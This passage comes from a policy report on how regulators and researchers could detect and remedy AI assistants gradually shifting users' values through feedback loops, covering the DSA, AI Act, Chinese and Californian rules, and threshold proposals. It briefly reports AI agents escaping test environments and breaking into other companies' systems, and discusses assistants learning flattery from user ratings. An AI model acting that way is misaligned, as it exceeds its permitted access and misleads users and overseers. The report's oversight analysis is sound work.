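A company can likewise update the version of an assistant that the control group uses halfway through an experiment, so researchers should put a fixed set of questions to every version throughout. A similar independent record would have shown when Facebook's feed changed. Michael Wagner, whom the Meta project appointed as its independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission". Metaxa and Engler conclude from two decades of social media research that researchers can't rely on companies to provide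 the necessary data.

### Observing the whole loop

Most outside audits observe only an assistant's answers. A few experiments measure changes in people, usually over days or weeks, and almost none observe what feeds back into training. Vadlamani and colleagues note that there are no good benchmarks for auditing how people and AI systems interact, and that it is unclear where to start.

Researchers could start by building a small feedback loop that they control. They could offer 1,600 volunteers a free assistant based on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain, and randomly assign each person to one of two versions. When someone asks about work, one version would mention family or friends in 60 per cent of its answers and the other in 40 per cent. Everything else would stay the same for six months.

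The researchers would ask both versions the same 50 career questions every week, 20 times each, to confirm that the difference persists. As in the year-long trial outlined earlier, volunteers would take the full values questionnaire at intervals, and again a month after the study ends. Even if half the volunteers dropped out, the remaining 400 in each group would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations.

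The last month of the study would test whether changes in people feed back into the model. Both groups would switch to the same version of the assistant, which mentions family or friends in 50 per cent of its answers. The researchers would then retrain one copy on the first group's ratings from that month and another on the second group's. Since both groups rated the same assistant, a consistent difference between the copies would have to come from the people.

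Suppose the retrained copies mention family or friends in 52 and 48 per cent of their answers. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 4, so the loop gain for this feature is about 0.2, and the difference would fade over further rounds. To check whether the remaining gap is due to chance, the researchers could also retrain copies on random halves of a single group's ratings and see how much those copies differ.

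Volunteers would probably keep using other assistants too, which would dilute the effect. The result would also apply only to the researchers' own retraining method, and a commercial assistant could have a very different loop gain.

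## Who has the right to inspect, and what they can order

Researchers can build a small feedback loop and inspect every part of it, but only the developer has the records of a commercial one. Outsiders need the developer's permission or a law that compels access to see those records. The most relevant European, Chinese and Californian rules were written to address other harms, such as illegal content, addiction and catastrophic accidents. How useful they are here depends on whether they cover gradual, unintended influence, who can see the data, and what those people can order the developer to do.

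### Whether the Digital Services Act covers ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's rulebook for online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, added ChatGPT to this group as a "very large online search engine". According to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. So as of December, it has not yet had to produce a risk assessment or undergo an audit under these duties.

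It's less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026). But many conversations don't involve a web search. If the nurse in the earlier example asked whether to apply for a manager's job, ChatGPT might answer without one.

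According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026), the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says it can examine ChatGPT's underlying functions and related systems "where applicable". Vermeulen and Lemoine argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the chat function could count as a related system, which OpenAI would then have to assess. Even if it doesn't, they think the assessment should cover the model's design and training data, because these affect the answers search users get.

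The social network X decided for itself what to assess, and none of its three annual risk reports assessed its built-in chatbot, Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. She concludes that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission is investigating, and its decision could also help settle how much of ChatGPT must be included in OpenAI's risk assessments.

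### What a company has to assess

Article 34 of the DSA, in the adopted text published by the Council of the EU, requires companies to assess their systemic risks at least once a year and before launching a function that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article covers "actual or foreseeable negative effects" of a service's design, functioning or use. Slow and accidental influence can count, because the article doesn't require intent or set a minimum speed.

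The harder part is showing that a change in values is a negative effect of a kind the article covers. Besides illegal content, Article 34 lists harm to:

- fundamental rights
- civic discourse, elections and public security
- public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, along with gender-based violence

A nurse who becomes more ambitious doesn't fit easily under any of these. A population whose political views grew more alike might come under civic discourse. Freedom of thought is another possible route. Article 34 doesn't name it, but introduces its list of rights with "in particular", which leaves room for others. Someone would still have to persuade a regulator, and the law gives little guidance. CMPF, a research centre on media freedom, points out that the DSA never defines "systemic risk".

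Companies sometimes add gradual effects to their assessments. Google's 2026 report included users' unhealthy relationships with chatbots as a new risk (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Under Article 34, companies must also consider how their "data related practices" affect the risks, and these practices arguably include retraining an assistant on users' ratings.

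Companies have to keep the documents behind each assessment for at least three years, which may be too short for investigating value drift. If researchers found in 2032 that a 2027 update had changed people's values, OpenAI could already have deleted the documents behind its 2027 assessment. The Commission can order a company to keep documents needed to check compliance, but it would have to do so before anyone knew the documents mattered.

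### Auditors, researchers and regulators

Article 37 requires an independent audit every year, at the company's expense. The auditor gets access to all relevant data and premises. To protect its independence, the auditor can't charge a fee that depends on the result, audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, or have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months.

The audit checks whether the company met its legal duties, not whether its users changed. If the auditor doesn't think Article 34 covers values, a company could get a positive opinion without having looked at them. After any other opinion, the company has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. A disagreement can therefore last for years. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running,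 and that Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site.

Researchers have a separate right to data under Article 40. Suppose university researchers suspect that a change in how OpenAI uses thumbs-up ratings has made ChatGPT's career advice more one-sided. They would apply to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that supervises ChatGPT with the Commission. The team would have to show that it is independent of commercial interests, disclose its funding, protect personal data and publish its results free of charge. The data would also have to be necessary for studying a systemic risk in the EU or the company's efforts to reduce it.

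OpenAI would then have 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. It would have to propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator would decide within a further 15 days. OpenAI might well raise a trade-secret objection to sharing records of how much weight each kind of feedback had in training. The team might then get a summary, or access on terms that keep the details confidential.

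According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the research organisation AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40 to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers are also entitled to any data publicly accessible on a service's interface, with fewer conditions. That access is useful for studying social networks but much less so for assistants, because most conversations with them are private.

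The Commission itself has the broadest powers. Article 40(3) makes companies explain how their algorithms work and how they tested them, but it mentions only platforms, and ChatGPT is officially a search engine. Article 72, however, lets the Commission demand access to the databases and algorithms of both platforms and search engines, and Article 69 lets it inspect premises and question staff. It can also appoint outside experts. It could therefore examine the ratings, the retraining and the results together, which few outsiders can do.

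If the Commission finds a breach, it can order the company to comply and fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. If a company offers to make changes, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. It can't order a fix merely because users' values have changed; it must find that the company broke a rule, for example by failing to assess a risk or take reasonable steps against it. Emergency orders require an urgent risk of serious damage to users, which a slow change would rarely pose.

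It is hard to predict how firmly the Commission would act on such a case. DSA fines so far total 870 million euros, including 550 million for the online shop AliExpress, according to Search Engine Journal. Reporting looks weaker than enforcement. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first EU-wide overview of systemic risks as largely a descriptive compilation. The Commission is evaluating the whole DSA and aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

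### The AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's separate law on AI systems and the models behind them. Article 5 bans certain manipulative systems, whether distorting someone's behaviour is the system's "objective" or only its "effect". Other conditions limit how far this ban covers accidental distortion. The system must use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. These must noticeably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

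The ban clearly wouldn't cover the nurse's assistant, since it told her nothing false and her new job isn't a significant harm. An assistant that learned from users' ratings to encourage someone's drug use comes much closer to violating it, but a company could still argue that neither a person nor the model used the technique purposefully.

The Act also has rules for providers of general-purpose models, the kind that power assistants. These companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice. It lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that providers of the most capable models must always examine, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code addresses influence that builds up over several turns and that people can't reasonably detect, which is relevant to feedback loops. But it describes the risk as a strategic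 distortion of beliefs or behaviour, which fits a propaganda campaign better than an assistant that has drifted towards career-minded advice because its users liked it.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of annual sales. The Act has no equivalent to Article 40 of the DSA, which gives independent researchers a right to data.

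The Commission has started by questioning companies. In November, its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters that it had asked the largest companies how they use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor the models after release. She said the Act requires both, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments and broken into other companies' systems. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which cites unnamed sources quoted by Bloomberg.

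Although these cases concern hacking rather than influence on users, they suggest how hard it would be for a regulator to notice value drift. Companies must report serious incidents, yet Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some of these from the press, and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A slow change in what people care about would produce no single incident to report.

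### China and California

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. An earlier draft, which the country's internet regulator published for comment in December 2025 and which isn't the wording now in force, barred providers from making dependence or control of users' psychology a design goal. It also required them to watch for signs of dependence and step in. The duty to watch for dependence would cover gradual, unintended effects, but it concerns how much people rely on a service rather than what they value.

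The draft also prohibited training on users' conversations without their separate consent. This would directly cut one route in the feedback loop from users back to the model. Larger services would have had to submit a security assessment to the authorities, who could order corrections. None of this would show the public or independent researchers whether users had changed. Monitoring people's emotional state also makes the privacy objection stronger.

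California has two relevant laws, both from 2025. One covers companion chatbots. It requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might mistake it for a person, to have a procedure for conversations about suicide, and to remind users known to be minors to take breaks. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law protects users in acute danger but does not cover an adult whose priorities slowly change.

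The other law applies to developers of the most powerful models. They must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines by deaths, serious injuries or very large financial damage. They must also explain how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an audit. Value drift would almost never meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

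### Promises and binding commitments

AI laboratories promised in September 2026 to bring in outside evaluators. These evaluators could see far more than someone who can only question a public assistant, but the promise does not specify what they will see or publish. In November the Commission was still analysing what companies had told it about their use of outside experts, so it is too early to treat the promise as working oversight. To examine the feedback loop, evaluators would need access to the training records as well as the model, and they would need to keep that access through several updates.

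Like the academics in the 2020 Meta experiments, these evaluators would depend on the company's permission. They should at least have the right to publish without its approval.

Article 45 of the DSA offers a middle option by encouraging companies to sign voluntary codes of conduct with measurable targets. Once a company signs one, its annual audit must check whether it kept its commitments. A code could, for example, commit companies to put the same questions to every new version of their AI systems and to survey volunteers about their values. Regulators wouldn't first have to prove that value drift exists.

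| Rule | Gradual, unintended influence | Who sees the data | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Yes, if it harms something Article 34 covers | Auditors, regulators and vetted researchers | Compliance, binding commitments, fines up to 6% of turnover |
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Unintended effects can count, but only with a manipulative technique and significant harm | Public authorities | Stop the banned practice, fines |
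| AI Act, general-purpose models | Partly, as harmful manipulation | The Commission and outside evaluators | Reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model, fines up to 3% of sales |
| China, December 2025 draft | Dependence, but not values | Authorities | Corrections |
| California, companion chatbots | No | The state gets reports on suicide risk | Courts can award damages and order changes |
| California, powerful models | No | The public gets risk policies, the state gets incident reports | Fines |
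| Voluntary evaluators | Depends on the agreement | Whoever the company admits | None |

### Remedies and what they cost

If an auditor finds that an assistant has become more one-sided and that its users' values have moved in the same direction, regulators could consider at least six remedies.

Withdrawing an update is the fastest remedy, and OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in about a day. Withdrawal stops further exposure but doesn't undo any change in users, who also lose whatever else the update improved. If the company trains its next version on ratings people gave while the update was live, part of the withdrawn behaviour may return, so an order to withdraw an update should cover those ratings too.

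A company can also change the feedback it trains on, for example by giving less weight to users' ratings and more to factual checks. Even a modest change can have a large effect in a loop. In the earlier loop-gain illustration, reducing the model's exaggeration from 1.5 to 1.2 times the user's lean would lower the gain only from 0.45 to 0.36 but cut the final shift from 2.7 points to 0.9.

A company that ignores users' ratings may be slower to learn that its assistant is confusing or wrong, because those ratings contain useful complaints as well as rewards for flattery. It may also lose engagement, as the recommender penalized for shifting users' tastes did in simulation.

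Marking AI-influenced data would let a developer give it less weight in training. A developer can label text its own assistant wrote and record which version a person had been using when they rated an answer. Labelling AI's influence on what people write themselves is much harder, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that paying people for new text doesn't solve the problem. Marking is therefore better for measuring the loop's strength than for breaking it, and it requires the company to keep more records about its users.

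Keeping a randomly chosen group of users on an older model would show what an update changed. Assistants have so many users that this comparison could detect very small effects. If about 39,000 people in each group all answered a values questionnaire, the standard formula gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. The company would have to run both versions and keep fixing their security problems. The comparison also misses any influence that the two versions share, so it can't replace a comparison with people who use AI less.

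The fifth remedy is to ask people weeks later whether the advice served them. By then, someone who followed bad advice may have found out, which makes flattery less likely to earn a good rating. But few people may answer. If 200 of 1,000 users reply and 160 of them are satisfied, the share of all users who are satisfied could be from 16 to 96 per cent. People whose values have changed may also approve of the advice that changed them. The company could reduce this problem by asking users at the start what they hope to achieve, then asking later about concrete results as well as satisfaction, but it would have to store more personal information.

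Finally, a company could pause retraining when a measurement crosses a set threshold. This breaks the loop because people's reactions no longer change the model, but the current model still influences people. A complete pause would also delay corrections and safety fixes, so pausing only the training that uses people's reactions would usually be better. How well this works depends on what the company measures and where it sets the threshold.

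### A proposal for thresholds

Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, proposes a system of thresholds for AI in settings such as hospitals and public services. It borrows from control engineering, where a sensor watches a machine and a controller corrects it when it leaves a safe range. The proposal tracks four signals, with these example limits:

| Signal | What it measures | Example limit |
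|---|---|---|
| Fairness drift | How far the system's outputs for a group have moved from a baseline | At most 0.05 |
| Autonomy | Share of decisions with meaningful human review | At least 0.80 |
| Explanation clarity | How well users understand the explanations | At least 4 out of 5 |
| Cognitive burden | Mental effort the system demands | No higher than the baseline |

If any signal crosses its limit, the system triggers a response, which could be retraining, more human review or a return to an earlier version. Basir suggests choosing the smallest response that brings the system back within its limits. A board of experts, advised by a council of affected people, would set and review the limits.

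None of the four signals measures users' values, and the autonomy score would be misleading for an assistant. Suppose a hospital's triage system makes 1,000 decisions and staff properly review only 750. The score is 0.75, which is below the limit and sets off the alarm. But someone who asks an assistant about a divorce always makes the final decision herself, so a simple count could give a perfect score even if she does whatever the assistant suggests.

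Fairness drift is more promising, because an auditor could use the same calculation to track what an assistant emphasises. Basir's example uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and runs from 0 to 1 when calculated in bits. Suppose 60 per cent of an assistant's career answers mention family at first, and the share falls by five points with every update. After four updates the share is 40 per cent, a large change for anyone seeking advice, but the divergence from the starting point is only about 0.03. It passes the limit of 0.05 at the sixth update, when the share reaches 30 per cent.

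The gradual fall eventually triggers the alarm because Basir compares each version with a fixed baseline. Comparing each version only with the previous one would give a divergence of about 0.002 each time, too small to trigger the alarm. But the proposal's rollback formula returns the system to the version just before the breach. In this example, that version mentions family in 35 per cent of its answers, so the rollback would recover only five of the 30 percentage points lost. For slow drift, a rollback rule should specify which version to restore, or require the company to bring the measurement most of the way back to the baseline.

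A threshold also has to allow for chance. A weekly test with a 5 per cent rate of false alarms will go off two or three times a year when nothing has changed. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce this to about once in eight years, provided the weekly errors are independent, but would add a week's delay. That delay matters little for a change that takes months. A sensible rule might be to start an investigation after the first alarm and pause training on users' reactions after the second.

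Basir describes how the system might work in hospital triage, self-driving cars and decisions about public benefits, but reports no experiment or deployment. He leaves working versions and field trials to future work. He calls the mathematics illustrative, and the limits in his table are also only examples. To set a real limit for an assistant, someone would first have to measure how much a given change in its answers changes the people who read them.
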